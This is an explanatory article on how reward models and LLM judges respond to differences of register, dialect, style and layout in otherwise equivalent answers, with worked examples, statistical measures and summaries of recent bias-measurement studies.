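# How reward models and automated graders score the same answer in different registers and styles

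## What graders are and what register means

Automated graders are computer systems that score or rank answers, usually ones written by another AI system. Developers of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) depend on them because people cannot read and rate millions of answers. During training, a grader's scores steer the model towards the kinds of answer that score well. After training, a developer can sample several answers to one question and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n. Developers also use graders to produce many of the results they rely on to compare models.

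In all of these uses, the score should reflect the quality of the answer. But the same advice can be written in the language of a medical journal, a clinic leaflet or a text message, and a grader may score those versions differently. Whether that is a fault is not obvious. Judging this requires knowing how a grader arrives at a score and what linguists mean by register, the variety of language that suits a situation.

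### Kinds of grader

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether regular exercise lowers blood pressure, and the chatbot answers.

A reward model takes in a question and one answer and returns a single number, with no explanation. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) write this as s = RM(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response, in *reWordBench*, a study of how stable these numbers are. Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model that already follows instructions and training it further on human judgements. If those judgements are ratings, training can reduce the squared difference between the model's number and the human one. If they are choices between two answers, training needs the formula described below.

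An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade answers. Users can give it a question and one answer and ask for a mark, say from 1 to 10, or give it two answers, labelled A and B, and ask which is better. Some reward models also compare answers in pairs. Wu and colleagues test three of these, and take the preference from the probabilities that the model gives to "A" and "B" as its next piece of text. A pairwise grader need not score each answer separately, so an effect of wording may show up only as a change in the verdict.

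A reference-based grader has a third input, a correct answer supplied in advance, and outputs whether the new answer matches it. This suits mathematics, where the reference may be a single number. For the exercise question, the reference might be "yes, it does", and the grader has to recognise that meaning however the chatbot words it.

A rubric grader works from a written list of criteria. For the exercise question, one criterion might be that the answer says exercise lowers blood pressure, and another that it mentions the effect depends on keeping the exercise up. The grader judges each criterion and adds up the points. In principle, wording matters less with a reference or a rubric, because the grader has more than a general impression to go on.

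### From choices to scores

Much of the human data behind reward models consists of choices: a person sees two answers and picks one. To turn choices into scores, developers borrow a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. The sigmoid converts the difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the sigmoid of 1.0 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people would pick A about 73 percent of the time. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by maximising the average of log sigmoid(r(winner)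 − r(loser)) over all the pairs in the data.

Now add 100 to both scores. A has 102, B has 101, the difference is still 1.0 and the prediction is still 73 percent. Nothing in the training objective fixes where zero lies. It's even a little worse than that, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. One could add 5 to every answer about blood pressure and subtract 3 from every answer about tax, and no prediction would change. A score of 2.0 on its own therefore says nothing about how good an answer is, and scores for different questions aren't comparable. Only the difference between two answers to one question carries meaning, and that meaning is quite definite: a difference of 1.0 stands for odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. (A reward model that learned from ratings is another matter, since its numbers inherit the raters' scale.)

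The formula also shows how a modest effect of wording can decide a comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answer A's better content adds 0.4 to its score on the reward model's scale, while answer B's register adds 0.5. B then scores 0.1 higher, and the formula predicts that people would choose it about 52 percent of the time. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring answer however small the margin, so it would discard A, the better answer. The training objective doesn't distinguish the effect of content from the effect of register, because a human choice records which answer won but not why.

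### Register

In everyday use, "register" often means how formal a text is, but linguists use the word more broadly. The standard account goes back to the British linguist M. A. K. Halliday and his colleagues in the 1960s. It rests on three features of a situation, which Matthiessen sets out in *Registerial cartography* (2014). Field is what is going on, including the subject matter. Tenor is who is taking part and how they relate to one another. Mode is the part language plays in the situation, including whether it is spoken or written. When a cardiologist writes to a family doctor about a patient's exercise plan and then explains the plan to the patient in person, the field stays roughly the same, but the tenor and mode change, and the language changes with them.

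Halliday's account of register begins with the situation, whereas the American linguist Douglas Biber has approached it by counting words and constructions. Biber and Conrad stress in *Register, Genre, and Style* (2019) that very few registers have words or constructions found in no other register. Registers differ mainly in how often they use the ones they share. Conversation and news reports both use nouns and pronouns, but conversation has more pronouns and news reports have more nouns.

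Those proportions move together, as a 1988 study established for English. *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation* (Biber and Egbert, 2024) describes the study. A program counted 67 linguistic features in texts from 15 written and 6 spoken registers, and a statistical method called factor analysis identified groups of features that tend to be frequent in the same texts. The most important grouping forms a scale from "involved" to "informational" language. Involved texts have more contractions, questions, "I" and "you", present-tense verbs, hedges and emphatics, while informational texts have more nouns, long words, prepositions and adjectives before nouns, and a more varied vocabulary. A text's position on the scale is the sum of its scores on the individual features. Face-to-face conversation averages about 35, personal letters about 20, general fiction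 near zero, and academic prose about −15.

Biber attributes the grouping to the features' related purposes. People talking in real time shorten words and refer to each other, while writers with time to revise can pack information into noun phrases. A request to make an answer "more formal" is therefore likely to bring longer words, more nouns and fewer contractions together, and any of them might be responsible for a change in the grader's score.

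The answers that graders score also have their own register. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave language models the first 500 words of human texts to continue and compared the results with the real continuations. Most of the models, which ranged up to GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote in a more informational style than the humans, though some reproduced the original style very closely. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, used the same 67 features to study seven open models in five registers, from conversation to news. Every model departed from the human pattern, and the larger ones were not reliably closer to it. The paper starts from the premise that a text can be correct in content and still not fit its register. A grader could therefore respond to either correctness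 or fit.

### Dialect, style and layout

Dialect is easy to confuse with register because both change the wording. In the passage that Matthiessen quotes, Halliday calls the dialect a person speaks "a function of who you are", whereas a register depends on the social context. Even someone who spoke only one dialect all their life would use more than one register every day.

A second difference between dialects and registers matters more here. In *Language as Purposeful*, a university course book in Halliday's tradition, Miller (2017) explains that dialects fundamentally say the same things with different grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, while registers differ mainly in meaning, and their wording differs as a result. If that is right, it should be easier to write the same answer in two dialects without changing its content than to do so in two registers.

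Register and dialect are not fully separate. Miller, following Halliday, notes that some registers call for a particular dialect, such as the standard language in official correspondence and slang in the pub. A grader that marks down a non-standard dialect in a formal setting could therefore appear to be enforcing an appropriate register. Halliday regarded the standard variety as a dialect like any other, but with a special social status.

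Individual style is the variation between writers in the same situation. Biber and Conrad hold that features of style reflect the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period rather than the demands of the situation. Matthiessen disputes this contrast, arguing that aesthetic effect is also a function. The distinction still holds in practice, since two doctors who write the same leaflet for the same patients may differ, one using short sentences and the other long ones. Biber and Conrad use "genre" to mean the conventional structure of a whole text, such as the way a letter opens and closes.

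Layout means formatting such as headings, bullet points and bold type. Halliday's mode arguably includes some of this, but layout is worth separating from register because a writer can turn a paragraph into a bulleted list without changing a word, while making it casual requires different wording.

### One answer in four versions

Here are four answers to the question about exercise and blood pressure.

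| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | Yes. Regular exercise, such as brisk walking, lowers blood pressure. You have to keep it up, because the benefit fades if you stop. |
| Technical | Yes. Habitual aerobic exercise reduces resting systolic and diastolic arterial pressure. The effect is contingent on continued adherence and attenuates after cessation of training. |
| Casual | Yep! Get moving regularly, even just brisk walks, and your blood pressure comes down. Gotta keep it up though, 'cause it'll creep back if you quit. |
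| Hedged | Possibly. Regular exercise, such as brisk walking, may lower blood pressure in some people. It probably has to continue, because the benefit seems to fade after stopping. |

The casual version reads like a friend talking. The technical version never uses "you" and stacks adjectives in front of nouns, as one specialist might for another. The plain version would suit a leaflet. These labels are judgements, because the answers are far too short for Biber's method. Nieth and colleagues report that its feature counts are stable for texts of 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) or more.

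The four answers say the same thing, in a strict sense, if any situation that makes one true also makes the others true. The plain and casual versions come very close to meeting this test. Someone could argue about whether "creep back" is slower than "fades", but it's hard to imagine anyone acting differently on the two.

The technical version fails the test in both directions, because it adds some content and leaves out other content. It adds the claims that systolic pressure (when the heart beats) and diastolic pressure (between beats) both fall, and that they do so at rest. It leaves out lifting weights, which "exercise" would ordinarily cover but "aerobic" does not, and the brisk walk, the only concrete suggestion in the answer. A grader that scores the technical version higher may be responding to the long words, the two extra claims, or both. Halliday's point about meaning applies here.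 One could remove those claims and keep the stiff vocabulary, but the result would no longer be how physiologists write, because that kind of precision is much of what the register is for.

The hedged version has almost the same register as the plain one but asserts less. If exercise lowered blood pressure in one person out of five and did nothing for the rest, the hedged answer would be true and the plain answer would mislead most readers. The plain answer implies that exercise may help some people, but the hedged answer doesn't imply the plain one. Which answer deserves the higher score depends on the medical evidence, and if that evidence is strong, "possibly" is a kind of error.

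Sameness of meaning comes in degrees, so researchers who build test sets have to accept something short of exact equivalence. Wu and colleagues say that a reward model should ideally give similar scores to inputs with the same meaning, but concede that exact equivalence is hard to maintain. For example, putting quotation marks around an answer doesn't change its meaning, but it might count as worse style and justify a lower score. They therefore make the same change to both answers in a pair and check whether the ranking holds. For some automatic rewrites, such as translation into Spanish and back, they also require the old and new text to score at least 0.7 on a measure of similarity in meaning. This filter is sensible, but a rewrite that drops the word "may" from a sentence would probably still pass it.

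Small losses of meaning in a paraphrase are easy to miss. In one example from Wu and colleagues, "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins" becomes a sentence saying that the ocean is home to a variety of creatures, including those three. The paraphrase drops the claim that these animals are common. That does no harm in an answer about sea life, but in an answer about a drug's side effects, "common" might be the most important word.

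Suppose a reward model scores the plain answer 2.1, the technical one 2.6, the casual one 1.4 and the hedged one 1.9. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores predict that people would choose the technical answer over the casual one 77 percent of the time. Some of the 1.2-point gap between those two could be credit for the technical answer's extra claims about systolic and diastolic pressure. Some could reflect an estimate of whether a worried patient or a medical student is asking, and the rest would be due to wording alone. How much, if at all, should the scores of these versions differ?

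## How a score gap between equivalent answers is measured

Researchers need many pairs of answers to show that a grader responds to register, because the score gap in a single pair could come from something peculiar to that question. Making good pairs takes up most of the researchers' effort.

Labeling a few thousand existing answers as technical or plain and comparing the two groups' average scores would be much easier, but it is misleading because the features of natural text are correlated. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the naive method. Suppose specialists wrote most of the technical answers, and specialists are right more often than other writers. The technical answers would then have the higher average even if the grader ignored vocabulary entirely. Collecting more answers doesn't help, since the new ones would have the same correlation.

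The goal is to measure how much an answer's score would change if only its register changed. Statisticians call the average of that change the average treatment effect. Measuring it requires two versions of every answer, and collections of naturally occurring answers almost never contain both.

### Making the pairs

The most controlled way to make a second version of an answer is to use a fixed rule or template, because the researcher then knows exactly what differs. A program can add typos to a third of the words, or fill the slots of one sentence frame with everyday words and then with technical ones. Rules work poorly for register, though, because register consists of dozens of features that vary together. A program that replaced "stop" with "cessation" but left the rest of a chatty sentence alone would produce an unnatural mix of formal and casual language.

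Researchers more often ask a language model to rewrite the answer. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, tell the rewriting model to make only small, targeted edits, keep the length and tone, and leave any mistakes uncorrected. They also use three rewriting models from different companies, because an effect that appears with all three is less likely to be an artifact of one model.

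Sometimes people have already written the same content in more than one way, so no machine rewriting is needed to create the pairs. *Style or Content?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses English translations of the Bible, aligned passage by passage. But these texts aren't answers to questions, the grader's training data probably included them, and a preference for one Bible translation over another is weak evidence of how the grader would score tax advice written in different styles.

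### Rewriting twice

Language models tend to clean up whatever they rewrite. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typos even when told to change only one feature. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore measures the combined effect of the feature and the clean-up.

Their remedy is to rewrite twice. Take a plain answer y to a prompt x. A model turns it into a technical version, y′, and then turns y′ back into a plain version, y″. The gap for this answer is

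R(x, y′) − R(x, y″)

where R is the reward model's score. The original answer drops out. Both y′ and y″ come from the rewriter, so both have clean spelling, and the subtraction removes its effect. For an answer that starts out technical, y′ is the plain version and y″ the technical one, so the gap is R(x, y″) − R(x, y′). Averaging these gaps over all the answers gives the estimated treatment effect. Reber and colleagues also average the two groups separately, because adding jargon to plain answers need not have the mirror-image effect of removing it from technical ones.

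A test of the method used a feature whose true effect on the score should be zero, which was whether a film review starts with a vowel. Typos were added only to the reviews that did. One review, which began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", scored −7.6. Its rewrite began with "Great" and scored −5.6. The rewrite of that rewrite began with "It" again and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite (the single-rewrite estimate) suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites (the double-rewrite estimate) correctly gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero as the typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

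Another test used a classifier that rates how positive a review is, a score that should not depend on length. The researchers altered the sample so that long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. As this correlation grew, the naive estimate of length's effect rose with it, the single-rewrite estimate fell slightly below zero, and the double-rewrite estimate barely changed.

On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects for length and complexity than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may come mostly from naive measurement. Of their features, complexity is closest to technical register, so older findings based on correlations between style and reward are somewhat suspect.

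The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that the score is a simple sum of the feature's effect and the effect of those changes. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if both assumptions hold. For register, both look doubtful. A model that makes an answer technical may well add precision, as "systolic and diastolic" did in the blood pressure example, while a model that makes it casual may drop detail. These changes depend on the direction, so their effects don't cancel and remain in the estimate. The second assumption fails if a typo lowers the score of a formal answer more than that of a chatty one. The vowel test was an easy case because changing the first word of a review hardly changes its meaning.

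### Checking meaning and register

Researchers have to check that both answers in a pair have the same meaning, regardless of how they made the pair. Human annotators can read both versions and compare the claims, but this is slow, and they miss small losses of meaning. A faster check uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

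Embedding similarity and human ratings can give different impressions of how close two versions are. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions for LLM judges. The embedding similarity between versions averaged 0.93, where 1 means identical. Human annotators, rating whether two versions asked for the same task, gave an average of 76 out of 100. The scales aren't interchangeable, but a reader who saw only the 0.93 would probably expect a closer match than the annotators found. Two versions can also score high despite a small change that matters, such as a dropped "may".

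Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) apply the strictest standard for equivalence. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, they excluded from their estimates all 51 answer pairs that a benchmark treated as equally good, because nobody had independently confirmed that the answers meant the same.

The register must also have changed. Biber's feature counts can show this, but most chatbot answers are too short for stable counts. Researchers can pool the counts over a whole test set, which shows that the register changed on average but not that it changed in every pair.

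Style classifiers can label each answer, but Liu and colleagues show that these labels can be misleading. They trained a classifier to tell two Bible translations apart, using different passages from each. It was right 94.9 percent of the time when the test passages were split in the same way. When both translations covered the same passages, accuracy fell to 55.3 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The classifier had mostly learned which passages went with which translation. Training on the same passages in both versions raised accuracy on the shared-content test to 86.7 percent. Similarly, a formality classifier trained on contracts and text messages might largely detect legal subject matter, which would make it useless for comparing two answers on the same subject.

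Wang and colleagues also checked for accidental changes by showing a language model the two versions and asking it to guess which feature differed. The guess matched the intended feature in the vast majority of cases. A large accidental change would have led to wrong guesses, though a small one might not have.

### Six pairs and six measures

The scores in this table are invented. Each row has a plain and a technical version of one answer, and a rival answer to the same question. We assume that people prefer both versions to the rival in every row. The last column shows which of the two versions people prefer when they compare them directly.

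| Question | Plain | Technical | Gap | Rival | Plain beats rival | Technical beats rival | People prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise and blood pressure | 2.1 | 2.6 | +0.5 | 2.4 | no | yes | plain |
| Sorting a list in Python | 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.2 | 0.3 | yes | yes | technical |
| Why the sky is blue | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.4 | 1.5 | no | no | plain |
| Choosing a statistical test | 1.3 | 2.0 | +0.7 | 0.9 | yes | yes | technical |
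| Unblocking a sink | 1.9 | 1.1 | −0.8 | 1.4 | yes | no | plain |
| Calming a crying baby | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.8 | yes | no | plain |

The mean score gap is the average of the gap column. The positive gaps add up to 1.8 and the negative ones to −1.8, so the mean is zero. Someone who reported only the mean would conclude that technical language doesn't affect the grader's scores.

A standardised effect size divides the mean gap by a standard deviation, so that reward models with different scales can be compared. Researchers often use the standard deviation of the scores. But a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores for different questions have no common zero, so the standard deviation of the gaps (0.72 here) is safer for that kind of model. If the mean gap is zero, the effect size is zero with either standard deviation.

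The flip rate is the share of comparisons whose verdict changes when the technical version replaces the plain one. The verdict changes on the blood pressure, sink and baby questions, so the flip rate is 3 out of 6, or 50 percent. The mean gap doesn't show this because the grader scores technical language higher on the four science and computing questions, by 0.45 on average, and lower on the two household ones, by 0.9, so the differences cancel out. A real reward model's preferences can also depend on the type of question. Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting features on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. It favoured only bold type on a broad mixture of prompts, but also strongly favoured lists on requests for how-to guides.

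A big gap doesn't guarantee a flip, either. The statistics question has the largest positive gap in the table, but its verdict stays the same because the rival is far behind. A test set full of close contests will therefore produce more flips than one with obvious winners.

Skew and miscalibration leave the rival out and compare the two versions with each other. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, define them for N pairs, where Δs is the score gap and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

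Skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δs > 0]

Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ | 1[Δs > 0] − 1[most people prefer the changed version] |

In the table, the grader prefers the technical version in four of the six pairs, so its skew is 67 percent. People prefer it in two, so the human skew is 33 percent. The grader and the people disagree on the blood pressure and sky pairs, so the miscalibration is 2 out of 6, or 33 percent. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that a grader's skew should ideally be close to the human skew, not necessarily 50 percent. Matching skews aren't enough, however, because a grader could prefer jargon as often as people do but in different pairs.

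They applied both measures to several features of answers, including jargon, with three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. A drawback of using the majority vote is that a grader that sides with one voter against two counts as just as wrong as one that all three voters oppose.

Finally, the drop in ranking accuracy measures the net loss of right verdicts when the register changes. The grader ranks the better answer above its rival in four of the six rows when the answer is plain and in three when it is technical, so accuracy falls 17 points, from 67 to 50 percent. This drop is much smaller than the flip rate because one flip, on blood pressure, turned a wrong verdict into a right one. *reWordBench*, by Wu and colleagues, uses this kind of measure.

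An LLM judge that only names a winner has no score gap to average, so only the other four measures apply. Six pairs would be too few for any of these figures to mean much, because one different verdict would move any of the percentages by 17 points.

### Verdicts that change anyway

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers because it generates each verdict as text, with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how much. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated identical comparisons at temperature 1 with two judges and 29 tasks. Verdicts flipped about 14 percent of the time on average, and 56 percent of the time on the least consistent item.

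Setting the temperature to zero ought to remove the randomness, since the model then always picks the most probable next word. It removes only part of it. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, all on one cloud platform. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, the flip rate was 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ayyagari puts the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at between 5 and 10 percent. On the items where Gemini's verdict ever changed, it flipped about 40 percent of the time. Those are the close calls, where a small effect of register would also do its work. The likely cause is rounding that varies with how the servers batch requests, but Ayyagari did not establish this. (Reward models that output a number directly don't generate text, so they have much less of this noise.)

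A 5 percent flip rate after a change of register would therefore be unusual for Haiku but not for Gemini. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) counts flips against each judge's own verdict on the clean text. This is sensible when judges start from different verdicts, but a single clean run can't show how many verdicts would have flipped with no change to the text. To measure that, the judge has to grade the unchanged text more than once. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

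Suppose a judge's verdict changes in 12 of 100 comparisons after a rewrite, and in 5 of 100 when the judge runs again on the same text. The excess is 7 percentage points. If the two sets of comparisons are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so even an excess of this size could be due to chance. The direction of the changes also helps. Two runs on the same text are interchangeable, so changes from A to B should be about as common as changes from B to A, whereas a real preference for formal language would push verdicts in one direction.

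The order in which a judge sees two answers can also affect its verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) swapped the order for 14 judges. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the swap changed between 2 percent of verdicts (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 38 percent (GPT-4o-mini). A judge can be consistent over repeated runs and still be sensitive to order. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 14 judges, but its verdicts also changed most often with order.

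Running every comparison in both orders helps separate the effect of wording from the effect of position. Usami and colleagues did this with 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but satisfied the same checklist, so neither deserved to win. Llama-3.1-8B always picked a winner, but it chose the same position in both orders for 58 pairs and the same answer for only 2. Qwen2.5-14B chose the same position for 32 pairs and the same answer for 27. Only a preference for the same answer in both orders can be evidence about wording. With a single order, both models would have shown a preference in nearly every pair, and the difference between the models would not have been visible.

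Usami and colleagues also gave judges two identical copies of one answer. They call a preference between the copies "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in darkness. Two judges, each tested with neutral and strict instructions, showed no preference on any of 102 items. That result shows only that the true rate is probably below about 3 percent. In a later run, gpt-oss-120b picked a winner between identical copies 2 times out of 102.

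Passing this test shows little about how a judge handles register. Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical answers in the earlier experiment, but it always picked a winner when the wording differed. Getting a judge to call more ties can also make it miss real differences. Stricter instructions cut Qwen2.5-32B's rate of unwarranted preferences from 26 percent to zero, but they also cut its success at spotting a small real difference in quality from 94 percent to 50 percent. A judge that always called a tie would have a flip rate of zero but could never identify the better answer.

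Computer programs allow a cleaner test, because it's possible to prove that two of them do the same thing. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 small tasks, each with two equivalent programs written differently, and confirmed the equivalence by running both programs on every permitted input. Three judges told to ignore style called all 96 pairs ties, whichever program came first, and still reliably preferred a correct program to a faulty one. So judges can ignore differences of form, at least when the equivalence is exact and the instructions are explicit. But the programs came from only eight simple templates, and two paragraphs of medical advice can't be proved equivalent in this way.

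The wording of the judge's instructions is another source of noise. Subasic and colleagues tested five models on a range of grading tasks, using the original instructions and four rewordings of each. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. With fixed instructions, repeated runs agreed almost perfectly, at 0.89. With reworded instructions, agreement fell to 0.24 overall, or 0.40 when averaged over the paper's breakdown by task and model. Ten human annotators who worked from the same rewordings still agreed at 0.80.

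Rewordings of the judges' instructions with higher embedding similarity did not produce more agreement, and some changed which AI system ranked first. When judges marked answers to factual questions for correctness, the ranking of systems changed in 43 percent of the comparisons between rewordings, although on one set of dialogues it never changed. A register effect that appears under one set of instructions might therefore vanish under another, and few researchers would notice, because testing several sets multiplies the cost.

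### Searching for unknown biases

To use these methods, a researcher must already know which feature to test. Wang and colleagues automated the choice. They count a feature as a bias if the reward model scores answers higher on average with the feature than without it, but an LLM judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5), used as a proxy for human opinion, prefers the version with the feature in fewer than half the pairs.

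The search begins by using the reward model to score answers from six open models. For each prompt, a language model reads the answers and their scores and proposes features that are more common among the high-scoring answers. Clustering reduces these proposals to 64 candidates. Each candidate then goes through the rewriting, scoring and averaging described above. The search keeps candidates with a high reward gap and a low judge preference, uses a language model to generate four variations on each, and repeats the process. It then tests the remaining candidates on new prompts with all three rewriting models.

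On Skywork-V2-8B, the search produced 17 final candidates from 7 of 20 prompt topics, and 10 of them held up statistically for both the reward model and the judge. The oddest was putting three spaces between words. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the search tested typos, which lowered the score by 0.40. It then tested doubled words, which lowered the score by 0.76, and extra spacing, which raised it by 0.91. In the next round, triple spaces raised the score by 0.41, and the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3 percent of the time. Someone testing by hand would probably not have tried this. Another of the 17 candidates was plainly a matter of register, the use of technical vocabulary from cognitive psychology in answers about whether the chatbot is conscious.

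Wang and colleagues planted artificial biases to see which ones the search would miss. It worked best when a fair share of the sampled answers had the feature and a fair share lacked it, and worked poorly when the feature was rare or nearly universal. This is a serious limit for register and dialect, because if none of the six models ever answers in Scots, the search is unlikely to propose Scots as a feature. The definition of bias also excludes preferences that the reward model shares with the judge. If both favour formal prose, the judge prefers formal answers more than half the time and the search discards the candidate.

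*RewardExplainer* (2026), another automated search, derives explanations from pairs of answers that a reward model has scored. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, it identified six suspected faults, including a bias toward polished or prestigious language. *BiasScope* (2026) applies automated search to LLM judges, and even powerful models have high error rates on its harder version of JudgeBench.

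### Tests fitted to one grader

Searching for biases requires knowing roughly what the grader should reward, which differs between graders. Making an answer casual shouldn't change a score for factual accuracy, but it should lower a score for professionalism. Metamorphic tests, which come from software engineering, are suited to this because they specify how two outputs should relate without specifying what either should be. For example, a test can require that the score stay the same when the answer becomes casual, or only that it not rise.

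*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) uses an AI agent to write these tests for each grader. The agent reads the grader's description, code and some sample inputs, works out what the grader needs to be able to do, and writes recipes that each pair a change to the text with its expected effect on the score. A panel of language model runs then checks that the recipe fits the grader's purpose, that the rewritten text contains the change, and that the expected effect applies to that text. A test case counts only if it passes all three checks. Multiplying their pass rates (0.812 × 0.708 × 0.987) gives about a 57 percent chance of that. The weakest step is making the change the recipe calls for (0.708).

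Ludwick and Hsiao compared their system, SANE, with the Judge Reliability Harness, a toolkit with a fixed list of tests that people wrote in advance. They ran both on graders for faithfulness to a source, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. SANE produced 77 validated groups of tests, of which 31 exposed at least one fault, while the Harness produced 21, of which 10 did. The Harness found no faults in the professionalism or toxicity graders. Both systems had about the same share of valid tests, so SANE's advantage came from writing more tests that suited each grader.

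More tests are useful only if they help identify the better graders. For faithfulness, Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models by how many tests they passed and compared that ranking with one based on human labels. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the fixed list. SANE's ranking used 165 test cases and the fixed list's used 55, so the fixed list's ranking would be noisier in any case. There is no such comparison for professionalism, the criterion closest to register. The professionalism grader's scores have a correlation of only 0.34 with human ratings of politeness.

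## Rewording and reformatting without a change of register

Making an answer more technical or more casual also changes its wording, and often its length and layout. If graders react to rewording itself, part of the score gap between a plain answer and a technical one is unrelated to register. To measure that part, researchers have to keep the register fixed and change only the phrasing, layout or length.

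### Paraphrase and reward models

*reWordBench*, by Wu and colleagues, builds on RewardBench, a widely used test set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They applied 28 transformations that should not change which answer ranks higher, such as adding spaces around punctuation or shortening variable names in code, and measured the drop in ranking accuracy. They tested seven reward models that score each answer separately and three pairwise models, all from the top of RewardBench's leaderboard in December 2024.

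Two of the transformations are ordinary rewording. For the paraphrase test, Llama-3-70B rewrote the prompt and both answers, with instructions to maintain the style and keep the meaning exactly the same. For back-translation, a translation program translated each text into Spanish and back five times. Both tests left out mathematics and code.

After paraphrasing, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 91 to 75 percent and InternLM2-20B from 88 to 80 percent. Five other models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, lost 10 to 15 points. Larger models did not necessarily lose less, since the 3-billion-parameter model lost 14 points and a 27-billion-parameter one lost 15. Back-translation lowered the scores of all seven models by 5 to 15 points.

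A clean paraphrase hurt the performance of most of these models more than typos did, though a person would probably find the typos more annoying. The Skywork 8B model lost 16 points when the text was paraphrased, but only 3 to 5 when 30 percent of the words had a wrong, extra or missing letter.

Rewording can also change which reward model looks best. The Skywork 8B model went from 3 points ahead of InternLM2-20B to 5 points behind it. Over the whole benchmark, the leader among the seven scoring models lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. Some of those 18 are adversarial edits that no ordinary writer would make, so the count overstates the effect of rewording. Still, a developer who picks a reward model for its small lead on RewardBench is probably relying partly on how the benchmark's items are worded.

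Even some transformations that cost little accuracy shifted the scores themselves a long way. (Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which reduced the losses.)

It's less clear that these drops come from wording alone. In the ocean-animals example, the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" becomes "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea." The meaning is the same, but "identify" and "inhabit" are a little more formal than "name" and "live in", despite the instruction to maintain the style. So the baseline already includes some change of register.

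Paraphrasing may also have changed the meaning, since Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand. A reward model they trained in the standard way lost 5 points on chat prompts and 12 on safety prompts after paraphrasing. On many safety prompts the worse answer is harmful, and a paraphrasing model might tone it down, which would narrow the real difference between the two answers. This is a guess, but it would explain why the loss was largest on safety prompts.

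### Why another test found almost no effect

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, ran a similar test and found that accuracy hardly changed. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions on subjects such as art, lifestyle and society, each from a user with known wishes. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that met the user's wishes and one that deliberately did not. Qwen2.5-32B then rewrote every answer with different vocabulary and syntax. Across six reward models, the change in accuracy ranged from −2.1 to +0.8 points, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the models' preferences are robust to paraphrasing.

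InternLM2-20B appears in both studies. It lost 8 points on *reWordBench*'s paraphrases and gained 0.3 points on these.

Much of that difference comes from where the model started. Suppose paraphrasing flips a share q of the verdicts, and right and wrong verdicts are equally likely to flip. If accuracy was a before, then afterwards it is

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q = a − q(2a − 1)

When the starting accuracy a is 1, every flip turns a right verdict into a wrong one, and when a is 0.5, flips in the two directions cancel and accuracy stays the same. InternLM2-20B started at 88 percent on *reWordBench*, so a loss of 8 points implies that about 10.5 percent of its verdicts flipped. It started at only 59.7 percent on Personalized RewardBench, because the reward models saw the question but not the user's wishes. The same flip rate there would lower its accuracy by only 2 points.

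Steady accuracy near 60 percent is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts stayed the same. The flip rate would have been more informative, but Ma and colleagues report accuracy instead. The formula is also crude, because close calls flip more easily than clear ones and wrong verdicts are more often close calls.

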